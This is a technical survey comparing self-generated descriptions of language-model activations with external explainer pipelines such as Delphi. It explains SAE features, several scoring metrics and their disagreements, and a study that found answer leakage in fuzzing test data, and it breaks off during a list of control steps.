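# Self-generated activation descriptions and external explainer pipelines: how they are scored and compared

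## Two ways to describe what an activation represents

Large language models turn text into long lists of numbers and transform them layer by layer to predict the next word. Interpretability researchers study what these numbers represent, and they often describe a quantity inside the model with a short phrase in plain English, such as "names of cities".

There are now millions of such quantities, too many for people to describe by hand, so researchers have language models write the descriptions in one of two ways. In an external pipeline, a separate model reads passages on which the quantity is high and summarises what they have in common. In self-interpretation, researchers insert the quantity, as a vector, into the model it came from (or a trained copy of it) and have the model complete a sentence about what the vector means. Several groups have compared the two approaches since 2024, and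 which one scored higher has varied with the scoring method, the models and the quality of the competing descriptions.

### Activations, features and decoder directions

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a vector, called an activation, for every token at every layer. In Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta used throughout these experiments, each activation has 4,096 entries.

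Trying to find out what each single neuron stands for mostly fails, because most neurons respond to several unrelated kinds of text. *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (2026) gives the usual explanation, which is that concepts correspond to overlapping patterns across many neurons. This arrangement, called superposition, lets a model represent more concepts than its activations have entries. The useful unit is therefore a feature, meaning a direction in the space of activations that stands for one concept. For example, in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) say that if a direction is active on the tokens "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris", then "city names" is a fitting description. They measure how active an arbitrary direction $v$ is on a token by the dot product of $v$ with that token's activation.

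Somebody still has to find the directions, and the standard tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. In the notation of Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SAEVerbalizer*, an SAE takes an activation $\mathbf{h}$ and computes

$$\mathbf{z} = f(W_{\text{enc}}\mathbf{h} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{h}} = W_{\text{dec}}\,\mathbf{z} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}.$$

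The vector $\mathbf{z}$ has one entry per feature and is much longer than $\mathbf{h}$. Each entry $z_i$ is the strength of feature $i$ on this token. In the simplest version, the function $f$ replaces negative numbers with zero. The second equation rebuilds the activation, and training pushes the rebuilt $\hat{\mathbf{h}}$ towards the original while keeping most entries of $\mathbf{z}$ at zero. *SAGE* (2025) gives a common form of the objective, $\|\mathbf{h}-\hat{\mathbf{h}}\|_2^2 + \lambda\|\mathbf{z}\|_1$, where the first term is the reconstruction error, the second grows with the total strength of the active features, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the second term relative to the first.

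Column $i$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the decoder direction of feature $i$, the vector that the feature adds to the reconstruction. Suppose the dictionary contains a city-name feature. When the model processes "Paris" in "She flew to Paris", that feature might have strength 6, a feature for France strength 3, and a few dozen others small values, with every remaining entry at zero. The SAE then rebuilds the activation as six times the city direction plus three times the France direction plus the small contributions and a constant. On the token "banana" the city feature has strength zero and its direction adds nothing. (The strengths are made up for the example.)

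The training objective does not refer to meaning, so a feature comes out of training identified only by a number. Neuronpedia, a public site that stores features and their descriptions, lists one feature from layer 11 of Llama 3.1 8B under the index 38129. To learn what a feature represents, researchers can look for the inputs that activate it most or use its decoder direction to intervene on the model (*Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models*, 2026). For example, Anthropic found a feature in its model Claude 3 Sonnet that is active on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in English, Japanese, Chinese and Greek. When the company turned the feature up, the model's replies began to focus on the bridge (Anthropic, *Golden Gate Claude*).

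A description drawn from texts depends on a row of $W_{\text{enc}}$, which determines the tokens on which the feature is active. A description drawn from the decoder direction depends on the corresponding column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, which determines what the feature contributes once it is active. The row and the column need not match exactly, so the two descriptions can differ without either being wrong.

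### From passages of text, or from the vector

The external route goes back to OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* from 2023, in which GPT-4 wrote and scored a description for every neuron of the much smaller GPT-2. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues built an open-source pipeline of the same kind for SAE features in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024). They run the model over 10 million tokens of text and record where each feature is active. For each feature, they then pick 40 short activating examples and mark the active tokens. An explainer (Llama 3.1 70B Instruct) receives these examples, but not the feature's decoder direction, and writes a concise description of the pattern. For the city feature, it would receive passages with "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris" marked and would ideally write "names of cities". A scorer, also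 a language model, then uses the description to predict where the feature is active.

The explainer's description depends heavily on which passages it gets. When Paulo and colleagues showed it only the passages that most strongly activated one feature of Google's Gemma 2 9B, it described the concept of a buffer, something that separates or shields one thing from another. With passages from the whole range of activation strengths, the description also included "buff", "buffs" and Buffy, the television character. Some features yield no passages. In one large dictionary for the same model, an average of 15% of the features in each layer were never active in the 10 million tokens, though most of them became active with longer contexts or a different corpus.

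Self-interpretation needs no corpus. In *Self-explaining SAE features*, Kharlapenko, neverix and colleagues (2024) asked Gemma 2B, a small Google model, for the meaning of the word "X" and wrote the start of the answer. They replaced the model's internal representation of "X" with a feature's decoder direction, multiplied by a number that sets its size (the injection scale). The model then finished the definition. The method assumes that if the vector encodes a coherent concept, the later layers will treat the placeholder as a word with that meaning, and the model will define it accordingly. The method accepts any vector with the right number of dimensions, including the complete activation at one token, which Li and colleagues also test. A pipeline based on passages is harder to apply to a complete activation, which belongs to one token in one passage and comes with no ready-made set of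 examples.

Meng and colleagues object in principle to describing a feature from the passages that activate it. They argue that a summary of these passages describes what they have in common, which may not be what the feature represents inside the model. The objection is fair, but starting from the vector can also lose information. Kharlapenko and colleagues studied a feature that activates most strongly on the word "compile" and weakly on some synonyms. The external label identified the word. Gemma 2B, given the decoder direction, described the broader meaning of compiling but didn't indicate that one particular word mattered most. Asking for a definition is also the wrong approach for a feature that tracks spelling or grammar and has little or no dictionary meaning.

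### Evidence and explainer

Comparing the two routes mixes two differences. The explainer receives either a set of passages or a vector, and it is either the model under study or another model. These can vary separately. Li and colleagues, for example, trained other models, including Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, to describe vectors taken from Llama 3.1 8B, using a learned linear map to carry each vector from one model's space into the other's.

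| | Evidence: activating examples | Evidence: the vector |
|---|---|---|
| **Explainer: a different model** | Paulo and colleagues have Llama 3.1 70B Instruct summarise passages that activate features of Gemma 2 9B. | Li and colleagues train Qwen3-8B to describe decoder directions from Llama 3.1 8B. |
| **Explainer: the model under study, or a copy** | A possible control: Llama 3.1 8B summarises passages that activate its own features. | Kharlapenko and colleagues have Gemma 2B define its own decoder directions. |

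When a model reading its own vectors outscores a larger model reading passages, there are at least two possible explanations. The vector may be better evidence, or the model may be better placed to interpret its own internals. A lower score is just as ambiguous, because the larger model may simply write better. Kharlapenko and colleagues acknowledge that the external labels in their comparison came from GPT-3.5, a weak explainer by then, working from only a few of the strongest examples, so a better external pipeline might have done better on the same features.

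Some experiments do change one thing at a time. Paulo and colleagues kept the evidence fixed and swapped the explainer. Descriptions by Llama 3.1 8B scored a little lower than those by the 70B model (a median of 0.70 against 0.74 on a test of telling activating passages from others), while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and human writers did about as well as the 70B model. So the choice of explainer matters, but less and less above a certain size. Li and colleagues gave different explainers the same evidence, the vector, to test for privileged access, the hypothesis that a model can learn to describe its own internals better than another model can. The control in the table's lower left cell would show how much a model gains from the vector when the explainer stays the same.

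The two columns are linked through training data. Li and colleagues and Meng and colleagues both train their explainers on Neuronpedia descriptions that external pipelines generated from passages. In use, the explainer receives only a vector, but it learned how to put vectors into words entirely from those descriptions.

### How much of the model is still "itself"

The word "self" covers three arrangements. In the simplest, the model is unmodified, so whatever it writes comes from abilities it already had. Kharlapenko and colleagues used Gemma 2B this way, choosing only the prompt, the insertion point and the injection scale.

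A second arrangement keeps the model frozen but trains a small adapter that adjusts each vector before insertion. Pepper, McKenzie and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts*, found that a very simple one goes a long way:

$$f(\mathbf{h}) = \alpha\,\mathbf{h} + \mathbf{b}.$$

It multiplies the vector by a learned factor $\alpha$ and adds a learned vector $\mathbf{b}$ that is the same for every input. For Llama 3.1 8B, this requires 4,097 trainable parameters, compared with roughly eight billion in the model.

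In the third arrangement, researchers fine-tune a copy of the model to describe activations from the original, which stays unchanged. Li and colleagues do this with Llama 3.1 8B. Meng and colleagues do it with three sizes of Gemma 3 and train only the layers after the point of insertion.

Researchers disagree about how much of this counts as self-explanation. Pepper and colleagues hold that a frozen model is the safest choice because the interpreter and the subject remain identical, which preserves whatever special access a model has to its own states. They add that fine-tuning introduces millions of parameters that can pick up spurious patterns. Li and colleagues concede in a footnote that their setup is not self-explanation in the strictest sense, since the trained copy no longer behaves like the original, but they argue that explaining the pretrained model is the more useful goal. An adapter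 can also affect the descriptions. When Pepper and colleagues fed theirs a vector of zeros, the model still produced generic descriptions in the style of the training labels, so some of what a frozen model writes comes from $\mathbf{b}$ rather than from the activation. These issues matter little for a labelling tool, but they matter a good deal for the claim that a model can report on its own states, which is most cleanly tested on an unmodified model.

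### Why a description needs a score

Language models write fluently whether or not they are right. Pepper and colleagues show this with a feature that is active on code for event handlers, the functions a program runs when, say, a user clicks a button. Given the feature's decoder direction at one injection scale, the unmodified model defined it as "a small hill or mound of earth". At a larger scale it wrote about a device that detects and reports events, and at a still larger scale about formal meetings. All three read like dictionary entries, and a reader couldn't tell from the wording that the first and last are wrong.

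External pipelines make less striking errors, such as giving labels that are too general. The existing label for the same feature, "The assistant should complete a code snippet", was so general that 51 features in the dictionary shared it. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) examined GPT-4's descriptions of neurons in GPT-2 XL and found high error rates even among the most confident ones. It also found little or no evidence that the neurons played the causal role described.

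Unlike outputs in most machine-learning tasks, activation descriptions have no correct answer to be compared with. Li and colleagues report noise even in the Neuronpedia labels they call "gold". Meng and colleagues measure how often their model's descriptions agree with Neuronpedia's, but warn that agreement does not establish correctness, because the references are themselves inferred from examples. The forum post *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* objects that the famous Golden Gate Bridge feature is named for its strongest activations, and that most of the time it is active, the text has nothing to do with the bridge.

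Researchers therefore treat a description as a prediction and check it against the model. They can test which passages activate the feature, whether new text written to fit the description activates it, or what the model writes when someone turns the feature up. For example, Neuronpedia lists three descriptions of feature 38129. Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote "scientific texts", GPT-5 wrote of specialised jargon from molecular biology and medicine, and o4-mini named a single protein complex, PRC2, and its effect on the proteins that package DNA. All three could fit the same handful of passages, but they imply different predictions about an astronomy abstract or a paper on some other protein. Whether a test separates them depends on the passages in it, and all three would pass a test that mixed football reports with papers about PRC2.

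## EleutherAI's external pipeline and the scores it uses

### OpenAI's simulation score

Most tests of this kind derive from the one in OpenAI's 2023 study of GPT-2. GPT-4 wrote descriptions of neurons and then served as the "simulator", reading a description together with new text and estimating how active the neuron would be on each token. The closer these estimates came to the true activations, the higher the score.

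Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues (2023), in *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations*, recount the original settings. OpenAI ran 60,000 random excerpts of 64 tokens through GPT-2 XL and, for each neuron, gave GPT-4 the five excerpts with the highest activations. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, carried the procedure over to SAE features. They rescaled every activation to a whole number from 0 to 10, picked the 20 fragments of text with the strongest activations and showed GPT-4 five of them. For the test they took five other strongly activating fragments and five random ones, 640 tokens altogether, and had GPT-3.5 estimate an activation for each token. The simulation score is the Pearson correlation between the true and the estimated values:

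$$\rho = \frac{\sum_t (a_t-\bar a)(s_t-\bar s)}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t-\bar a)^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_t (s_t-\bar s)^2}}$$

Here $a_t$ is the true activation on token $t$, $s_t$ is the simulator's estimate, and $\bar a$ and $\bar s$ are their averages over all the test tokens. The score is 1 when the estimates rise and fall in exact proportion to the true activations and about 0 when the two are unrelated. Because the formula subtracts the averages and divides by the spread, the simulator's scale of 0 to 10 need not match the scale of the true activations. Among the first five features in one of Cunningham and colleagues' dictionaries, "instances of the letter 'W' and words beginning with 'w'" scored 0.55, "legal terms and court case references" 0.19, and "actions performed by a subject or object" −0.11.

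Random text would be the fairest test, but 640 random tokens usually contain no strong activation of a rare feature, which leaves almost nothing to correlate. Cunningham and colleagues therefore mix strongly activating fragments with random ones, a method called top-and-random scoring. This makes the task easier, and their scores were significantly lower with random fragments alone.

It can also hide the fact that a description is too broad. In a July 2024 blog post, EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, gave the example of a feature that is active on the word "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The description "the word 'stop'" is too broad for this feature, but a simulator that marks every "stop" could still reach a high correlation, because nearly every "stop" in the strongly activating passages follows one of those two words.

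More than 1,000 of GPT-2 XL's 307,200 neurons received descriptions that scored at least 0.8, OpenAI reported, while the vast majority of descriptions scored poorly. Correlation was itself a substitute for a more expensive check. As Atkinson and Feucht (2024) explain in their course notes *Automated Interpretability*, OpenAI's gold standard was to replace the neuron's real activations with the simulated ones while GPT-2 was running and measure how far the model's predictions moved:

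$$1-\frac{\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{JSD}\big(m(x,\,n=s(x))\,\|\,m(x)\big)\big]}{\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{JSD}\big(m(x,\,n=\mu)\,\|\,m(x)\big)\big]}$$

In this formula, $m(x)$ is the model's normal next-token predictions on text $x$, $n=s(x)$ marks a run with the simulated activations, and $n=\mu$ marks a run with the neuron fixed at its average. The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) measures how far apart two sets of predictions are. The score is 1 if the simulated values leave the predictions unchanged and 0 if they do no better than the average. OpenAI found that plain correlation was a reasonable proxy for this score and mostly used that.

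OpenAI acknowledged that the choice had a drawback. A neuron that is active on full stops might be used to predict that the next word needs a capital letter, or to count sentences. The description "full stops" would correlate equally well with its activations in both cases.

### Caching, sampling and prompting

Paulo and colleagues, a team of four with three members from EleutherAI, kept OpenAI's division between explainer and scorer but mostly replaced simulation with tests that need less compute. Their code became the library Delphi, which the forum post *Automating interpretability with agents* calls the current standard for labelling SAE features.

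The researchers first cache activations by splitting the 10 million tokens into stretches of 256 and storing every non-zero activation with its position. Fewer than 60 features are active on any one token. The corpus has to be large because many features are rare. In a dictionary of 131,000 features for Gemma 2 9B, about 30% of the features in each layer were active no more than 200 times in the sample, compared with around 10% in a dictionary of 16,000 features. A feature with fewer than 200 activations can barely supply the 40 passages that the explainer reads and the 100 that the scorer needs, especially if several activations fall in the same passage.

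According to EleutherAI's *Automated Interpretability* documentation, the Delphi library then builds short windows of text around the activations and splits them into a training set that the explainer uses and a testing set that the scorer uses.

The explainer's 40 windows can be the ones with the strongest activations, or they can be drawn from each of ten equal groups (deciles) of all activating windows, sorted by strength. For the "buffer" feature, where the wider sample had brought in "buff" and Buffy, the scorer could tell activating passages from others with 93% accuracy using the wider description and 74% using the narrow one. For a feature about food and leftovers, the strongest examples worked better. The explainer used them to write a fitting description of people eating, serving and storing food, which gave 89% accuracy, compared with 54% for the vague sentence about prepositions,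 articles and quantity that it wrote from a random sample.

The choice of examples mattered much less over a test bed of more than 500 features, where the median score was 0.74 for sampling from the deciles and 0.72 for the strongest examples. This small advantage also comes partly from the test, which draws evenly from the deciles too. EleutherAI had seen the same pattern in earlier experiments and remarked that matching the distribution of the explainer's examples to that of the test should raise scores. A description generated from a decoder direction is not matched to the test in this way.

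Paulo and colleagues prompt the explainer with 32-token windows, putting double angle brackets around the active tokens and listing their activation strengths after each window. They also tell it to keep its explanation short and not to list alternative interpretations, and they include a few worked examples. In one, the marked phrases are "over the moon", "till the cows come home" and "than meets the eye", and the sample explanation is "Common idioms in text conveying positive sentiment."

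This format follows Lee and colleagues, who found that OpenAI's original layout wasted tokens by printing an activation value after every token. OpenAI's prompts averaged 2,338 tokens, compared with 886 for a version that used brackets. With GPT-3.5 as the explainer, the bracketed version also raised the average simulation score from 0.17 to 0.19, and an even simpler version that listed the active words after the plain text raised it to 0.21. With GPT-4 the differences disappeared, so the choice of layout doesn't seem to matter with a stronger explainer.

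Other refinements made little difference. The median detection score was 0.71 with ten examples, 0.74 with forty and 0.73 with sixty. Asking the explainer to reason step by step took much more computing time without a significant gain. The 32-token windows are a limitation, because a feature that depends on text from a paragraph earlier will appear to have no pattern.

### Detection, fuzzing and generation

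An SAE feature is at zero nearly all the time, so most of the variation in its activations is between active and inactive. Paulo and colleagues therefore conclude that a description should work as a classifier, letting a reader sort passages into active and inactive ones. In their tests, the scorer answers yes or no instead of giving numbers as the simulator does.

In detection, the scorer (usually Llama 3.1 70B Instruct) receives the description and five passages in random order, with no tokens marked. It returns a list of five ones and zeros, where a one means the passage should activate the feature. For each feature, the researchers use 100 activating passages, ten from each decile, and 100 random passages on which the feature stays at zero. The score falls if the description is so broad that the scorer accepts inactive passages, or so narrow that it rejects active ones. Naming the wrong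 token doesn't lower the score as long as the description picks out the right kind of passage.

Fuzzing tests whether the description fits the specific tokens on which the feature is active. The scorer again receives the description and five passages, but some tokens in each passage are now marked, and it answers 1 for a passage only if every marked token fits the description. In some passages the marked tokens are ones where the feature is active, and in others they are chosen at random.

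What the test measures depends on where the wrongly marked passages come from. In the July 2024 version, EleutherAI took seven activating passages from each decile, marked five correctly and moved the marks in the other two to random inactive tokens. The version that Neuronpedia documents instead puts random marks on 100 passages in which the feature is not active. If the city-name feature were wrongly described as "travel", the scorer in the earlier version might see "She flew to Paris" with "flew" marked and wrongly accept it. In the later version, it might see a recipe with "butter" marked, which it could reject from the topic alone. The later version is therefore easier to pass with a description that has the right subject but the wrong word.

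The earlier version may have been too hard, as EleutherAI found that the scorer had spotted almost none of the wrongly marked passages. The scorer can also do well at fuzzing when the description lacks context. If the description mentions a common word but not the setting in which the feature is active, the marks supply the missing information, and only detection will reveal the gap.

In generation scoring, a language model reads the description and writes ten passages that should activate the feature. The researchers then run the model under study on these passages, and the score is the share that activate the feature. The score depends much more on whether the cases the description covers activate the feature than on whether it covers every case that does. In the earlier "stop" example, passages written from the narrow description "'stop' after 'don't'" could score ten out of ten, although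 the description leaves out "won't". Passages written from the broad description "the word 'stop'" might be about bus stops and fail, but they might also all happen to contain "don't stop" and pass. The score therefore depends partly on which passages the writing model tends to produce.

EleutherAI tested generation scoring on 300 descriptions of GPT-2 features, and a significant fraction produced no activating passages. It could not tell whether the model writing the passages was too weak or the descriptions left out essential context. According to Atkinson and Feucht, a related method called SASC reports how many standard deviations the average activation rises above its level on unrelated text, so the score also reflects how strong the activations are.

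Two further scores ask no questions at all. Embedding scoring uses a small model of 400 million parameters that turns texts into vectors, and ranks passages by how close their vectors lie to that of the description. Surprisal scoring takes a language model without chat training and measures how much more probable a passage $\mathbf{x}$ becomes when the description $z$ precedes it, compared with a fixed filler $\tilde z$ ("Various unrelated sentences"):

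$$\log p(\mathbf{x}\mid z)-\log p(\mathbf{x}\mid \tilde z).$$

In both cases the final score is the probability that a randomly chosen activating passage ranks above a randomly chosen non-activating one. Paulo and colleagues also propose an intervention score, for features that are easier to describe by what the model writes when they are amplified.

### From answers to a single number

Detection and fuzzing leave the researcher with a list of right and wrong answers, and there is more than one way to condense it. Write TP for the active passages that the scorer accepts, FN for those it rejects, FP for the inactive passages it accepts and TN for those it rejects. Precision is the share of accepted passages that are active, $TP/(TP+FP)$, and recall is the share of active passages that the scorer accepts, $TP/(TP+FN)$. Two common summaries are

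$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN}, \qquad \text{balanced accuracy} = \frac12\left(\frac{TP}{TP+FN}+\frac{TN}{TN+FP}\right).$$

A hypothetical example shows why the choice matters. Suppose a detection test has five active and five inactive passages. With description A, the scorer accepts all five active passages and three inactive ones. With description B, it accepts three active passages and no inactive ones.

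| | Active passages accepted | Inactive passages accepted | Precision | Recall | F1 | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Description A | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.70 |
| Description B | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.80 |

A scores higher on F1 and B scores higher on balanced accuracy, although both metrics are computed from the same answers. This happens because F1 leaves out true negatives, so B gets no direct credit for its five correct rejections. In the same test, a description so vague that the scorer accepts everything would have an F1 of 0.67 and a balanced accuracy of exactly 0.50.

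F1 also depends on the ratio of active to inactive passages. EleutherAI's detection test of July 2024 used 50 activating passages and 20 inactive ones, so accepting every passage would give an F1 of 0.83. EleutherAI reported balanced accuracy for this reason. In real text, inactive passages far outnumber active ones, since most features are active in less than 0.1% of the corpus. If one passage in a thousand were active and A kept its error rates, the scorer would accept that passage along with about 600 inactive ones. F1 would fall to about 0.003, while balanced accuracy would stay at 0.70. B may also be less precise than it looks. A description with a false-acceptance rate of 10% would make no errors on five inactive passages 59% of the time. Testing on a hundred inactive passages gives a much better estimate, but a rate of 1% would still be hard to detect, and it would mean about ten false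 passages for every true one if one passage in a thousand is active.

Random inactive passages are also easy to reject. Paulo and colleagues acknowledge that such passages cannot show whether a feature is active on a word everywhere or only in one setting, because the word seldom appears in them. Delphi now has an option that searches for inactive passages close in meaning to the activating ones. For the "stop" feature, that search might return sentences about bus stops, and the broad description would then score lower. The explainer can also receive some of these similar passages, which should make it less likely to write the broad description.

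Publications report different summary metrics. Neuronpedia's fuzzing score is balanced accuracy. Delphi logs F1 and the full confusion matrix, from which the other metrics can be computed. Paulo and colleagues use equal numbers of active and inactive passages, so their accuracy and balanced accuracy are the same. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) lists studies of vision and language models that use recall, precision, F1, accuracy, overlap measures and several kinds of correlation. A score of 0.75 is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the formula and the proportion of active to inactive passages.

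### How far the scores agree

Paulo and colleagues measured a baseline by giving the scorer descriptions at random. The median score was 0.51 for detection, fuzzing and embedding, and −0.02 for simulation. Genuine descriptions by Llama 3.1 70B had medians of 0.74 for detection, 0.76 for fuzzing and 0.29 for simulation. Since guessing scores about 0.5 in detection, a score of 0.70 is only 40% of the way from chance to a perfect score. Individual scores near the baseline are also noisy, since a quarter of the random descriptions scored 0.58 or more in detection.

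To see whether the scores measure the same thing, the researchers computed all of them for 800 descriptions of features from four layers of Gemma 2 9B. They report Spearman correlations, which compare the order in which two scores rank the descriptions:

| | Detection | Simulation | Embedding | Surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.41 | 0.30 |
| Detection | | 0.44 | 0.71 | 0.62 |
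| Simulation | | | 0.28 | 0.15 |
| Embedding | | | | 0.79 |

The scores fall into two groups. Simulation and fuzzing depend on finding the right token, while detection, embedding and surprisal depend on recognising the right kind of passage. Fuzzing also partly belongs to the second group, as expected if the scorer can sometimes reject a wrongly marked passage by its topic. Detection and simulation scores correlate weakly (0.44), mostly for reasons other than a weak simulator. On a smaller set of 100 features, replacing Llama with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the simulator raised the correlation only from 0.31 to 0.38.

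Individual features help explain some of the disagreements between fuzzing and detection scores. One feature in layer 8 is active on "is" in sentences such as "This is needed because Magento…", and the explainer described it as verbs linking a subject to additional information, "often in a formal or descriptive tone". This description scored 0.90 on fuzzing, because the scorer recognised a marked "is" as a linking verb, but only 0.43 on detection, because almost any English sentence contains such a verb and the description does not specify which ones activate the feature.

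Another feature in the same layer responds to web addresses with query parameters. Its description scored 0.97 in fuzzing and 0.19 in simulation. Fuzzing only required distinguishing marked links from other marked text, whereas simulation required identifying which parts of the address the feature was active on.

Embedding scores can be lower or higher than simulation scores. One feature is active on "plus", and its description mentions logical operators and conjunctions. The simulator correctly picked out the word from this description and scored 0.73. But a sentence about installation costs is not similar in meaning to a description of conjunctions, and the embedding score was 0.43. Another feature's description mentions words of movement and direction. The embedding model matched it to passages that mention motion and scored 0.74, but the simulator marked the wrong verbs and prepositions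 in those passages and scored 0.04.

Paulo and colleagues also asked people to rate 81 descriptions against passages on a four-point scale. The lowest rating was "not related to the text", and the highest was for descriptions that account for the activation of the tokens. Fuzzing matched these ratings most closely (0.69), followed by simulation (0.60) and detection (0.59). Surprisal (0.34) and embedding (0.32) matched them much less closely. Because the highest rating refers to tokens, the scale may favour scores that work at the token level.

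These correlations do not show that two scores would rank two descriptions of the same feature in the same order, which is what a comparison of self-interpretation with an external pipeline needs. The 800 descriptions belong to different features, and some features are easier to describe than others. Easy features tend to score well on every test and hard ones badly, which raises the correlations.

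Comparing human writers with language models suggests that different scores sometimes rank them differently. Human writers only matched Llama 3.1 70B in detection but beat it in simulation, 0.36 to 0.29, over 100 features. *Automating interpretability with agents*, by contrast, reports that researchers who wrote descriptions with Neuronpedia's tools scored 58%, against 84% for Delphi. EleutherAI had already warned that people do not necessarily write with fuzzing and detection in mind, and that descriptions humans find good may need other tests.

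Scores also depend on which model does the scoring. For the same descriptions, the median detection score was 0.70 with Llama 3.1 8B and 0.74 with the 70B model, and simulation scores rose from 0.26 with the 8B model to 0.33 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Good explainers often differ by no more than this, so scores from studies that used different scorers are not comparable.

### Why scoring needs held-out activating text

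Testing an external pipeline's explanations on new passages shows whether they generalize. An explainer given passages about Tokyo, NYC and Paris could write "the words Tokyo, NYC and Paris", which would fit every passage it saw but fail on one about Nairobi. If the test used the original passages, that list would score higher than "names of cities".

In self-interpretation, the explainer has no passages to copy from, but the vector alone doesn't show whether its description is correct. "Names of cities" is a claim about when the feature is active, and the only way to check it is to run the model on text and record the feature's activations. The text must include passages that activate the feature. Otherwise, a description that fits nothing would get a perfect score, because the scorer would correctly reject every passage. Generation scoring doesn't need a corpus, but its passages are all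 generated from the description, so they are unlikely to reveal uses of the feature that the description leaves out.

A fair comparison scores both descriptions on the same passages, which must be new to the external explainer because it would otherwise have seen some of the answers. Passages used to select a description are no longer held out either. If a researcher generates ten descriptions from one vector at different injection scales and keeps the one with the best detection score, the final score must come from new passages.

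Even then, the tests favor the external explainer, because detection, fuzzing and simulation all measure how well a description predicts when a feature is active, and the external explainer worked from examples of that activity. A description generated from the decoder direction may instead capture what the feature contributes to the model's output, and score lower for it. Rare features are left out altogether. Cunningham and colleagues skip any feature whose activation varies within fewer than 20 of their 50,000 fragments, and Delphi can't test a feature that is never active in the cached text. Self-interpretation can still describe such features, but detection and fuzzing can't check those descriptions, so published averages cover only features for which an external pipeline would also have had examples.

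## Tests of whether the scores measure the description

Testing on new passages stops an external explainer from scoring well by listing what it has already seen, but the scorer may still not need the description. If activating and inactive passages differ in a visible way unrelated to their meaning, a scorer could tell them apart with the wrong description or with none. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, looked for such differences in the test data of four public pipelines and found them in three, including Delphi and the fuzzing runs stored on Neuronpedia.

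### How the answer got into the fuzzing data

Chen's main sample contains 500 random features from an SAE for GPT-2 small. Neuronpedia stores 1,001 fuzzing runs for these features, nearly all with Gemini 2.0 Flash or Llama 3.1 70B as the scorer. Each feature has 20 activating passages and five inactive ones. The way the software prepares these passages reveals the correct answer.

The software cuts each activating passage to 17 tokens around the strongest activation, which falls on the ninth token in 91.3% of cases. It marks every token whose activation is at least 30% of the passage's maximum, nearly always including the ninth. Inactive passages have no active tokens, so the software marks random positions. But it restarts the random number generator from the same seed for each passage, so a feature's inactive passages all have marks in the same positions, almost never on the ninth token.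 Inactive passages also have more marks, an average of 3.6 compared with 1.9 for activating passages, because the software sets the number by counting every active token in the activating passages, including those below the 30% threshold.

For a city-name feature, "Paris" would be marked in the middle of its passage, while a recipe would have four marks elsewhere. A rule that answers yes whenever the ninth token is marked requires no information about cities. Over the 1,001 runs, this rule reached a balanced accuracy of 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models that had the description.

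Neuronpedia stores the scorers' answers but not which tokens it marked, so Chen rebuilt the marks from the code and had to infer which version had produced them. If the software had drawn new random positions for each inactive passage, the rule would score only 0.880 and beat the scorers on about half of the runs. A second rule uses only the number of marks, so it doesn't depend on their positions, and it scores 0.969. The answers can therefore be predicted from the number of marks even if the rebuilt positions are wrong.

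There is a limit on what any such rule can score. If $P_+$ and $P_-$ are the distributions of mark patterns on activating and inactive passages, then

$$\text{balanced accuracy} \le \tfrac12\big(1+\mathrm{TV}(P_+,P_-)\big),$$

where TV, the total variation distance, is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when they never overlap. This also suggests a remedy, which is to give each inactive passage the mark pattern of a randomly chosen activating one. The distance is then 0, and a rule that uses only the marks can do no better than chance. Chen derived this remedy but did not build or test such data.

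Other scoring setups contain different forms of this cue. The version of Delphi that Chen tested doesn't centre its passages by default, but it marks the same position in every inactive passage and in only 4.3% of activating ones, so a rule based on that position scores 0.978. Detection avoids this problem because it doesn't use marks. In OpenAI's simulation data, each neuron's five most strongly activating passages come first in the file. Predicting activity only on those five gives a correlation of 0.227, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's simulations, although GPT-4 never saw the order of the file.

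### Whether the scorers used the cue

A cue in the data does no harm if the scorer ignores it. The stored scorers did much worse than the ninth-token rule, which suggests that they weren't following it. Chen also examined three scorers on a separate set of 50 features, where each scorer had 16 passages that the rule would get wrong. Eleven were activating passages with no mark on the ninth token, and the scorers correctly accepted 9, 9 and 10 of them. The other five were inactive passages with a mark on the ninth token, and all three scorers correctly rejected all five.

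The number of marks may still have had a weaker influence, since sixteen passages are too few to rule one out. Scorers tended to be more accurate on features where the counting rule was also more accurate (a Spearman correlation of about 0.3). This could mean that the scorers used the count, or that features with few, sharp activations are easier for both the scorers and the rule.

A model trained on such data can learn to predict activations without the description. Chen trained a small text encoder on the stored passages to predict which tokens are active, and it reached a correlation of 0.526 on new features. The same encoder trained with blank descriptions reached 0.438, or 83% of that.

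To remove the position cue, Chen cut new 64-token passages from web text at random offsets, so that the strongest activation could fall anywhere. The main scorer was Jev, a commercial model that chooses among fixed answer options instead of writing text. With Jev as scorer, the average simulation score over 49 features was 0.478 on Neuronpedia's passages and 0.331 on the new ones. The new passages are also longer and include a larger share of inactive text, so the cue may not account for the whole drop. The ranking of the features changed less than their average score, with a Spearman correlation of 0.732 between the two sets of scores. Chen found no harmful reordering on a test fixed in advance.

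### The shuffled-description control

On the new passages, Jev's score fell from 0.331 to 0.013 when Chen gave it descriptions belonging to other features. This is strong evidence that it was using the descriptions. The control is cheap and works with any score that has a description as input:

1. Fix the test passages for every feature, including the marks and the order.
2. Score each feature's own description on its passages.
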